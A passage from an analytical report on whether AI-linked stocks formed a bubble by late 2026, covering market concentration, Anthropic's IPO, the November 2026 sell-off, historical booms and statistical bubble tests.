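There is also little history to test the forecast against. Only nine non-overlapping ten-year periods fit between 1930 and 2024, and few of them began with high concentration, so a model can fit those cases well and still predict badly.

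Yardeni QuickTakes' *Lost Decade Ahead For Stocks With Only 3% Annual Returns?* argued that even Goldman's best case might be too low. It forecast that fast productivity growth would bring returns of about 11% a year, including dividends. The S&P 500 stood at about 5,865 when Goldman published its forecast. It closed at 7,291.60 on 4 December 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *US stocks closed lower; Technology lags while Health Care leads the rally* (2026), a gain of about 11% a year before dividends. For Goldman to be right about the whole decade, the index would have to return an average of less than 1% a year from then until late 2034.

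Two good years don't refute a ten-year forecast, but in November 2025, with concentration higher than before, another Goldman team made a more optimistic forecast of 6.5% a year. That is still below the historical median of 9.3%, and Fortune (2025) reports that the team again cited high valuations and concentration. It is reasonable to expect somewhat lower returns than in the past decade, but not to put much weight on a particular figure.

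### How index funds could push prices up

An index fund buys the companies in an index in proportion to their value, without judging whether their prices make sense. Critics say this pushes up the largest shares, but the effect is weaker than it sounds because the fund buys the same fraction of each company. If an investor puts in $1 billion, the fund buys $80 million of a company with an 8% weight and $1 million of one with a 0.1% weight. The first company is also 80 times larger, so the purchase should not obviously raise its price by a larger percentage.

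When investors switch from actively managed funds to index funds, they shift money from smaller companies to larger ones. At the end of 2023 the average company in an active fund benchmarked against the S&P 500 was worth $146 billion, compared with $242 billion in a large fund that tracked the index. Rising concentration can in turn prompt more switching, because clients tend to leave funds that lag their benchmarks. Mauboussin and Callahan find that only 30% of US mutual funds beat their benchmarks in an average year of rising concentration, compared with 47% when it was falling.

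In a February 2024 survey of leading economists, 30% thought that investors who want a diversified index fund should consider alternatives to weighting by market value, 45% disagreed and 25% were uncertain. Those who agreed were partly worried that weighting by market value makes a fund hold too much of any overpriced company.

The rules for admitting new companies matter more for the AI labs. In 2024 the S&P 500 normally required a company to be profitable both in its latest quarter and over the last four quarters combined. Under that rule, Anthropic's $23.3 billion loss in the third quarter of 2026 would keep it out until it reports results for the third quarter of 2027, unless it earned more than that in the three quarters between. Unless the committee that runs the index uses its discretion to make an exception, S&P 500 index funds can't be holding up Anthropic's price.

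The Nasdaq-100 can admit companies faster. SpaceX listed in June 2026, and Greenberg reported in mid-July that it was joining the index. On that timetable, Anthropic could join around the turn of the year, and traders who expect this have a reason to buy its shares first. On 2 December, the mortgage lender Rocket Companies rose 3.32% after the S&P 500's owner said the company would join that index, while the S&P 500 itself barely moved, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026).

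Index funds' demand for a large, newly listed company depends on how the index counts its shares. The S&P 500 weights companies by the shares available to trade, leaving out those of any holder with more than 10%. Applying only that rule to Anthropic would exclude Amazon's and Google's shares and leave about 9.6 billion. If index funds owned a quarter of the available shares, they would need 2.4 billion, more than twice as many as Anthropic sold in its IPO. If the index also left out shares that holders are not yet allowed to sell, the funds would need only about 280 million. They would then have to buy more as each lock-up expired, at about the same time as employees and early investors became free to sell.

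The scarcity of shares may be the larger influence on Anthropic's price for now. Stan reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said demand for AI shares far exceeds supply. Altman has an interest in saying so before OpenAI's IPO, but his claim is consistent with the large swings in Anthropic's price on a small number of tradable shares.

### How a fall in a few companies would spread

The hyperscalers' stakes in the labs link the labs directly to the index. At $126 a share, Google's 13.4% of Anthropic is worth about $226 billion. If the price halved, Alphabet would lose about $113 billion, most of a year's profit. That is only about 2.5% of Alphabet's August market value, so rational investors should not react much to the loss itself, although they might worry about what it implied for Google's cloud sales to Anthropic. Amazon is more exposed. Its holding, including shares it has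 yet to receive, is worth about $440 billion, and halving that would cost it the equivalent of almost a tenth of its March market value.

Borrowing could make a fall in share prices worse. Some investors buy shares with loans from their brokers, who can sell the shares if prices drop too far. Morningstar reports that these loans exceeded $1.2 trillion in December 2025, 36% more than a year earlier. Market concentration also means a large fund may have to sell good shares to cover losses on AI shares, though this can happen in any market where many investors own the same companies.

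### The November 2026 sell-off

Falls in share prices in the autumn of 2026 were a small test of these links. In October Alphabet lost half a trillion dollars of market value in one day after reporting slower growth in search advertising, according to Landymore. On 5 November the S&P 500 fell 4.4%, its worst day since April 2025, and the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%. KIRO 7's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026) attributes this to fears that Democratic midterm victories would lead to moratoriums on data centres. Nvidia fell 9.26%, and AMD and Micron fell more than 17%, according to Radar Digital's *Nasdaq falls 5.52% and enters correction amid AI stock selloff* (2026).

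If the AI-linked 49% of the S&P 500 had fallen by 9% and nothing else had moved, the index would have lost 4.4%, which matches its fall that day. The Dow Jones average, which covers 30 large companies, also lost more than 1,800 points, or over 3%, so investors probably sold other shares too. The fall is weak evidence of a bubble, because limits on data centres would reduce the future sales of companies that build or supply them.

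Anthropic listed two weeks later. US indexes fell to seven-month lows on its first day of trading, and Asian markets dropped by up to 4% early the next morning. Landymore reports that Anthropic then fell 12% and the Nasdaq 3.7%, and blames insiders who sold immediately. But most insiders could not have sold, because their lock-ups had not expired. Anthropic's fall also probably caused little of the Nasdaq's, since AI shares had already been falling for weeks.

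Revell (2026) reports in *Stocks wrap up negative November on a positive note* that stocks fell over the month, but AI shares had started to recover. On 1 December the S&P 500 closed at 7,404.20, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026). On 4 December technology shares fell 3.8%, health-care shares rose 1.6%, and the index lost 1.5%. This fits Bianco's finding that the two halves of the market have lately moved separately. Anthropic's shares rose 4% that day, which suggests that something other than news about the wider technology sector moved them.

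### What households could lose

Share ownership in the United States is even more concentrated than the stock market. Carlson reports that the richest 10% own 87% of shares. A fall in AI shares would therefore cost most households little directly, but it could still hurt them if shareholders cut their spending.

In October 2025 Gita Gopinath, a Harvard economist and former deputy head of the International Monetary Fund, estimated in The Economist that a stock market fall as large as the dot-com crash would cost US households more than $20 trillion in wealth and lower consumption growth by about 3.5 percentage points. US consumers spend roughly $20 trillion a year, so this implies that yearly spending would fall by about 3.5 cents for each dollar of wealth lost.

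That rate gives a rough estimate of the effect of a fall limited to the largest AI-linked companies. The ten American companies on Sarkar and Wells's list were worth about $23 trillion in March. If they lost half their value and US households owned all of them, households would lose about $11.5 trillion and spend about $400 billion a year less, a little over 1% of US output. Foreign investors own a good part of these companies, so the effect through household wealth would be smaller. Rich households may also cut spending by less than average when their shares fall.

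The estimate leaves out jobs and investment. If lower share prices made it harder to finance data centres, construction workers and equipment suppliers would lose income even if they owned no shares. Companies would also find it harder to raise money by selling shares, which labs that still spend more cash than they bring in depend on doing.

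## What do past technology booms and statistical tests suggest?

Single cases from past technology booms can support either side of the argument about AI. Some investors were right about a new technology and still lost most of their money, while others made fortunes on shares that looked far too expensive when they bought them. Economists have looked for firmer evidence by counting the outcomes of every large price rise and by testing share prices for growth that feeds on itself.

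### British railways in the 1840s

In 1843 Britain had about 2,000 miles of railway. The early lines paid good dividends, and promoters launched hundreds of new companies. Railway shares roughly doubled between the start of 1843 and August 1845, and in 1846 Parliament passed more than 250 acts authorising new lines. Buyers usually paid a small deposit on a share, and the company called for the rest as it built the line. The calls continued for years after prices began to fall, so many owners had to sell some shares to pay for others. By 1850 railway shares had lost about two-thirds of their peak value.

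By 1850 the railway network was about three times as long as in 1843 and carried about three times as many passengers. But rival companies had built lines between the same towns, so revenue per mile fell and the average dividend dropped below 3%. Most of the gains went to passengers and to businesses that sent goods by rail. AI's customers could gain in the same way if competition between the labs lowers prices.

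Historians disagree about whether railway investors could have known that profits would disappoint. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician whose work Sarkar and Wells cite, argues that reliable traffic figures at the time showed that demand could not produce the profits investors expected. Estimates of how much revenue AI data centres need use the same kind of calculation. The economic historian Gareth Campbell found that railway shares were not much more expensive, relative to their current dividends, than other companies' shares. Investors failed to foresee how far those dividends would fall. If Campbell is right, comparing multiples would have given little warning, and the largest AI-linked companies pass the same comparison today.

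The railway boom was also larger relative to the economy. Railway construction took about 7% of Britain's national income at its peak in 1847, roughly twice the 3.6% of US output that the highest forecast of AI infrastructure spending implies.

### The dot-com boom

In March 2000 the S&P 500 traded at 28.3 times its companies' profits over the past year, against an average of 17.0 over the previous twenty years, according to a commentary by the broker Charles Schwab on Advisor Perspectives (2026). That month the chief strategist of Goldman Sachs set a year-end target only 5% above the index's level, but the index took 13 years to close above that target. The Nasdaq Composite fell 78% by October 2002 and did not return to its peak until 2015.

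An early warning of a crash was almost as costly to follow as a wrong one. In December 1996 Robert Shiller, an economist who later won a Nobel prize, warned the head of the Federal Reserve that share prices were irrationally high. The S&P 500 then roughly doubled before losing nearly half its value, and even at its lowest point it stood above its level on the day of the warning.

Wang and Chen note that Eli Ofek and Matthew Richardson explain internet share prices by disagreement among investors. Optimists could buy freely, but pessimists found it hard to borrow shares to bet against them, so the optimists set the price. Ofek and Richardson link the collapse partly to the many lock-ups that expired around the peak. Anthropic's first large lock-up expires on 15 December.

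### Cisco and Amazon after the peak

Cisco, which made the equipment that carried internet traffic, was already very profitable in 2000, while Amazon sold books and other goods online at a loss. The last row of the table shows the price that would have been fair with perfect foresight, calculated by discounting each share's later payouts and value at 10% a year.

| | Cisco | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
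| Highest close | $80.06, March 2000 | $106.69, December 1999 |
| Multiple at that price | about 220 times the year's profit | about 22 times the year's revenue |
| Lowest close afterwards | $8.60 (−89%) | $5.97 (−94%) |
| Back above the earlier high | December 2025 | October 2009 |
| Fair price in hindsight | about $10 | about $350 |

Cisco's yearly profit per share rose from $0.36 in 2000 to $2.55 in 2025, despite a loss in its 2001 financial year, when customers stopped ordering and it wrote off over $2 billion of unsold stock. But its price-to-earnings multiple fell from about 220 to about 31 over the same period, which cancelled the sevenfold gain in profit. Buyers at the peak earned nothing in more than 25 years apart from dividends, which Cisco began to pay in 2011.

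Amazon made its first yearly profit, $35 million, in 2003 and earned $59 billion in 2024. Someone who bought the stock at its 1999 high and held it until March 2026 had about 40 times their money, a return of 15% a year. Much of that gain came from cloud computing, which Amazon entered in 2006 and nobody could have forecast in 1999.

The profitable market leader was eight times too expensive, while Amazon, then a loss-making bookseller, was cheap. Neither current profit nor a price-to-sales multiple would have shown which was the better investment. But Amazon is one survivor from a period when hundreds of internet companies listed. It was also worth only about $37 billion at its dot-com peak. If Anthropic's market value rose 40-fold from $2.3 trillion, it would reach $92 trillion, around three times annual US GDP. Anthropic's buyers therefore face a risk like that of Amazon's buyers, without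 the chance of the same return.

Sceptics apply the Cisco precedent mostly to chipmakers, which sell the equipment for today's boom. *Strategist Defends Semiconductor Rally Despite Bubble Fears* (Phillips, 2026) describes a podcast in early June on which investor Josh Brown raised the precedent and a Fidelity strategist defended the rally. Chip shares peaked less than three weeks later. Like Cisco's, Nvidia's sales depend on customers who are spending heavily ahead of their own revenue. The precedent fits less well on price, since Nvidia's P/E was about 42 in August.

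### Do the labs lose more than Amazon and Uber did?

Optimists point out that Amazon and Uber lost money for years before they became very profitable. Bernstein and Cummings reply that the labs lost more than twice as much per dollar of revenue in 2025 as Uber did in 2016, and more than five times as much as Amazon did in 1999. Company accounts show operating losses of about 79 cents per dollar of revenue for Uber and 37 cents for Amazon, so the Amazon multiple is nearer four or five.

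| Company and period | Operating loss per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|
| Amazon, 1999 | $0.37 |
| Uber, 2016 | $0.79 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $1.60 |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 (adjusted) | $1.09 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $1.76 |
| Anthropic, first nine months of 2026 | $0.04 |

The comparison was fair for 2025, but it no longer fits Anthropic. The company made an operating profit of about 9 cents per dollar of revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and a loss of 3 cents in the third. Amazon reported its first profitable quarter about two years after 1999, and Uber first made a yearly operating profit in 2023.

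The comparison still holds for OpenAI, even on an adjusted measure that makes its finances look better. Bernstein and Cummings calculate that OpenAI lost about three-quarters as much in one year as Uber did in eight. OpenAI's funding would also be harder to replace. Amazon raised almost $700 million from a bond sale in February 2000, weeks before the market began to fall, which helped it survive. If investors stopped funding AI next year, OpenAI would have to cover a shortfall of tens of billions of dollars a year.

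Losses per dollar of revenue are hard to interpret unless we know what causes them. Baker compares Anthropic with the apple seller in an old joke, who buys apples for 10 cents, sells them for 5 and hopes to make it up on volume. The comparison doesn't fit, because the apple seller loses money on every sale and Anthropic has a gross margin of about 85%.

Uber and Amazon are also the wrong sample for judging the odds of success, because people remember them for having succeeded. Webvan, an online grocer that went public in 1999, lost almost $11 for each dollar of revenue that year and was bankrupt by July 2001.

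### How often a boom ends in a crash

Counting every boom, including those that ended quietly, avoids this problem. In *Bubbles for Fama*, Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2017) took up Fama's challenge to show that a price rise can predict a fall. They studied 48 US industries between 1926 and 2014 and defined a run-up as a return of at least 100% over two years, both in total and in excess of the market. They also required a return of at least 50% over five years, to exclude recoveries from a slump. They defined a crash as a fall of at least 40% from a high point within the next two years.

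They found 40 run-ups, and 21 of them crashed.

| Run-ups | Number | Average return, next year | Average return, next two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ended in a crash | 21 | −5% | −42% |
| Did not crash | 19 | +21% | +46% |
| All | 40 | +7% | 0% |

Fama is right that a run-up does not predict unusually low returns, because the market as a whole also returned 0% over those two years. But it does predict a higher chance of a crash. An industry picked at random had a 14% chance of crashing within two years. After a 50% run-up the chance was 20%, after 100% it was 53%, and after 150%, 80%. The chance of a further large gain did not rise to match. Only 18% of the industries that had doubled went on to beat safe government debt by 40% in the next two years.

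Even correct warnings came too early to be much use. In the 21 cases that crashed, prices rose another 30% on average between the month the industry first met the definition and the peak. German technology shares first met it in March 1998, and investors who bet against them then would have waited 23 months for the peak.

Crashes were more likely after run-ups in which volatility increased, companies issued a lot of new stock, newer companies rose more than older ones, and the gains came late and fast. In the US data, sales growth did not distinguish the run-ups that crashed from those that did not, so the AI labs' fast revenue growth is weaker protection against a crash than it seems.

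The forty cases are also not all independent, since four are parts of the dot-com boom and several more come from the late 1920s. Greenwood and colleagues checked their results on another 107 run-ups, in 31 other countries, and 53 of them crashed. This supports the main finding, though many of those booms happened at the same time.

Other base rates are weaker because they start from booms already regarded as bubbles. Fortune (2026) cites research by Michael Hartnett of Bank of America on ten stock-market bubbles since 1900, which on average lasted a little over two and a half years and gained 244%. By January the Nasdaq-100 had gained 130% since the end of 2022, but that list can't show how often a 130% rise continues without a crash. Klement reports in *If people talk about a bubble, it’s unlikely to crash soon* that about three-quarters of boom-and-bust shares had halved within a year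 of their peak, but the sample contains only shares that eventually halved.

The investor Jeremy Grantham (2026) uses a broader rule in *Valuing AI*, defining a bubble as a price two standard deviations above its long-run trend after inflation. He mentions only a few genuine exceptions among more than 300 cases, such as oil after 1970, and concludes that US shares will fall back to trend. The rule does not show when they will fall, and they have counted as a bubble under it for a long time.

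### Do AI shares meet the definition?

According to a Bloomberg report carried by ThinkAdvisor (2025) in December 2025, the research firm Ned Davis found that chip shares met the criteria of Greenwood and colleagues. Chipmakers accounted for three of the nine industry groups that had done so since 1991. Twenty-nine companies in the S&P 500 met the same criteria individually, and 18 of them were in AI.

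The later path of chip shares looks a lot like the study's typical crash. *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the main index of chip shares ended 2025 at 7,083 and reached a record of 14,635 on 22 June, a further gain of 107% in less than six months and more than three times the study's average. The index then fell by more than 10% in both October and November, the first time since 2008 that it had fallen that much in two consecutive months. *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%* (Ehsan, 2026) puts it at 9,362 on 4 December, 36% below the record.

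The study's threshold for a crash is a 40% fall from the record, which would put the index at about 8,781. The index probably closed below that on 24 November. It had not closed above 10,000 since 13 November, and it then lost 10.73% on the 20th and 7.88% on the 24th, so only a gain of almost 7% on the one trading day in between would have kept it above the threshold. But the study uses monthly returns, and at the end of November the index was down 35.5%. By that measure chip shares have not crashed yet, though another day like 4 December would take them to the threshold.

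An investor who sold at the end of 2025 because of the warning would still have done worse than one who held, as the index has risen 32% since. Whether the warning was useful depends on what happens over the next year.

Nobody can apply the definition to the labs, because it requires two years of share prices and an industry of at least ten listed companies. Two of the warning signs do apply. SpaceX and Anthropic sold at least $168 billion of shares to the public within six months. Anthropic, the newest of the large AI companies, also saw its shares rise 4% on a day when the chip index fell 6.4%, though one day is weak evidence for the second sign.

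### How the test for explosive prices works

A second approach is to examine how the price changes over time. Suppose a share is worth $80 based on its expected cash flows but trades at $100. The extra $20 will never produce any cash, so investors who require a 10% return will hold the share only if they expect the extra to grow to $22 next year and $24.20 the year after. If there is also a 20% chance each year that the extra vanishes, it must grow by 37.5% in each year it survives. A bubble should therefore make the price rise faster and faster, which ordinary prices rarely do for long.

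The test most economists use comes from Phillips, Shi and Yu (2013), in *Testing for Multiple Bubbles 1*. It rests on one regression, an equation fitted to past data:

Change in price = a + b × previous price + effect of recent changes + noise

If b is zero, the price wanders at random, and its level tells nobody where it will go next. If b is negative, the price tends to return to some normal level. If b is positive, a higher price leads to larger rises, so growth feeds on itself. The procedure has four steps:

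1. Fit the equation to one stretch of the data and divide b by its margin of error. A large positive result suggests explosive growth in that stretch.
2. Keep the end date and repeat with every earlier start date that leaves enough observations. Keep the largest result.
3. Move the end date forward by one period and do the same again, up to the latest price. Every date now has its own largest result.
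4. Run the same search on thousands of simulated prices that wander at random, and find the level that only 5% of them exceed. If the real price exceeds it, the test reports a bubble, which starts when the result for a date rises above that date's own threshold and ends when it falls back.

Trying every window of at least 30 observations in twenty years of monthly prices takes more than 22,000 regressions. An older version of the test always starts from the first observation. It can miss a second boom that follows a crash, because the crash makes the whole series look as though it returns to a normal level. Trying every window avoids this problem because some windows contain only one boom. Keeping only the largest of so many results would produce many false alarms if the simulated prices did not go through the same search.

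The test in *Testing for multiple bubbles* (Phillips, Shi and Yu, 2015) found the well-known historical bubble episodes in the S&P 500, whereas the older test found far fewer.

### What the tests find for AI shares

Basele, Phillips and Shi (2025), in *Speculative bubbles in the recent AI boom*, report bubbles in the market and in six of the Magnificent Seven, all but Apple, from December 2022 to January 2025. Their companion paper, *From Innovation to Speculation*, finds the exuberance concentrated in a few companies such as Nvidia. Phillips and Shi are among the economists who developed these methods.

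Sarkar and Wells think such tests raise too many alarms. Large price swings tend to cluster, and a test that assumes steady volatility can mistake a turbulent period for an explosive one. They adapt the older, single-start test by using thresholds that allow for changing volatility, setting different thresholds for the start and end of a bubble, and requiring the signal to last at least two months.

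They apply it to daily prices of twelve companies between 2018 and 2026: Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Tesla, Nvidia, TSMC, Broadcom, ASML, Micron and Palantir. For 2022 to 2026, the older test detects explosive prices in eleven of the twelve, while the corrected one detects them in six, namely Alphabet, Nvidia, TSMC, Broadcom, Micron and Palantir. For 2018 to 2020, the correction reduces the count from ten companies to one, Tesla.

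The corrected test dates Nvidia's bubble from November 2023 to September 2024. It also finds bubbles that began at TSMC in September 2025 and at Alphabet and Micron in October 2025, and all three were still going when the data ended in 2026. The test finds a bubble in the Nasdaq index between April 1995 and September 2000 but none between 2020 and 2026. Basele and colleagues, however, reported a bubble in the market for part of the 2020–2026 period, so the answer depends on how the test treats volatility and on how many bubbles it allows.

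The evidence for individual companies is also weaker than the dates suggest. Sarkar and Wells estimate how strongly each price's growth depends on its past level, with a 95% range for each estimate. Only Micron's range lies entirely above the threshold for explosive growth. The ranges for Alphabet and TSMC, which they single out as current bubbles, include the value for a random walk. Their test also misses many simulated bubbles. It catches 98% in some simulations where the bubble begins a fifth of the way through the data, but only about 64% in some where it begins halfway.

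The 1995 alarm shows the risk of acting on these tests. The Nasdaq rose about sixfold after April 1995, and at the bottom of the crash in 2002 it was still about a third higher than when the alarm began. An investor who sold at the alarm would have done better by holding, even though a bubble was starting.

### Explosive prices can come from explosive profits

A more basic limit of these tests is that they use only the price. If a company's profit grows by 1% every week and its shares always trade at 25 times that profit, the price also grows by 1% a week. Each rise is then proportional to the previous price, so the regression gives a positive b and the test classifies the price as explosive, even though the shares are no more expensive relative to profit. Using the logarithm of the price solves the problem for steady growth, but not for growth that speeds up.

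Nvidia's case is similar. Sarkar and Wells date its bubble from November 2023 to September 2024. Over that period, the share price rose to roughly two and a half times its starting level, while profit over the previous twelve months rose from about $19 billion to $53 billion, or 2.8 times, so the shares became cheaper relative to profit. At the end of November 2026, after their worst month since 2022, they stood at $152.55, still well above their price when the supposed bubble ended. Micron, which has the strongest statistical evidence of a bubble, also contributed most to the S&P 500's recent profit growth.

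This doesn't show that either company is fairly priced. Profits can be explosive because customers are overspending, as Cisco's were in 2000. The price then rises and falls with profits, and the error is in the forecast of future profits, which the test doesn't measure. The test can also miss constant overpricing. If a share always trades at three times its fundamental value, its price grows no faster than that value, and the regression finds nothing unusual.

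Wang and Chen propose a way round the problem by combining several methods, but they report no new test results. They would estimate each company's fundamental value from its cash flows, subtract the logarithm of that value from the logarithm of the price, and run the explosive-price test on the difference. They would also measure media hype, new share issues and whether data-centre spending can pay for itself, and look for price patterns in which growth accelerates as oscillations get faster. A segment of the AI industry would count as a fragile bubble only if several of these indicators agreed.

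Wang and Chen conclude from existing evidence that AI is a real technological revolution with bubbles in some parts of it. They expect the strongest signs of a bubble in private valuations, application software and speculative data centres, and weaker ones in profitable suppliers such as chipmakers. Sarkar and Wells found explosive prices mainly among chipmakers, but their sample has no private companies and almost no software, so it can't show whether Wang and Chen are right. The two papers also measure different things, since Wang and Chen's prediction for chipmakers is about the signals that remain after allowing for profits.

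For Anthropic, the proposed measure varies widely with the valuation used. At the 4 December price, the difference in logarithms is zero using Damodaran's best-case revenue, 0.36 using his valuation with the IPO cash included, and about 2.8 using New Constructs' lowest scenario. The company's price history is too short to test whether the gap is growing explosively.
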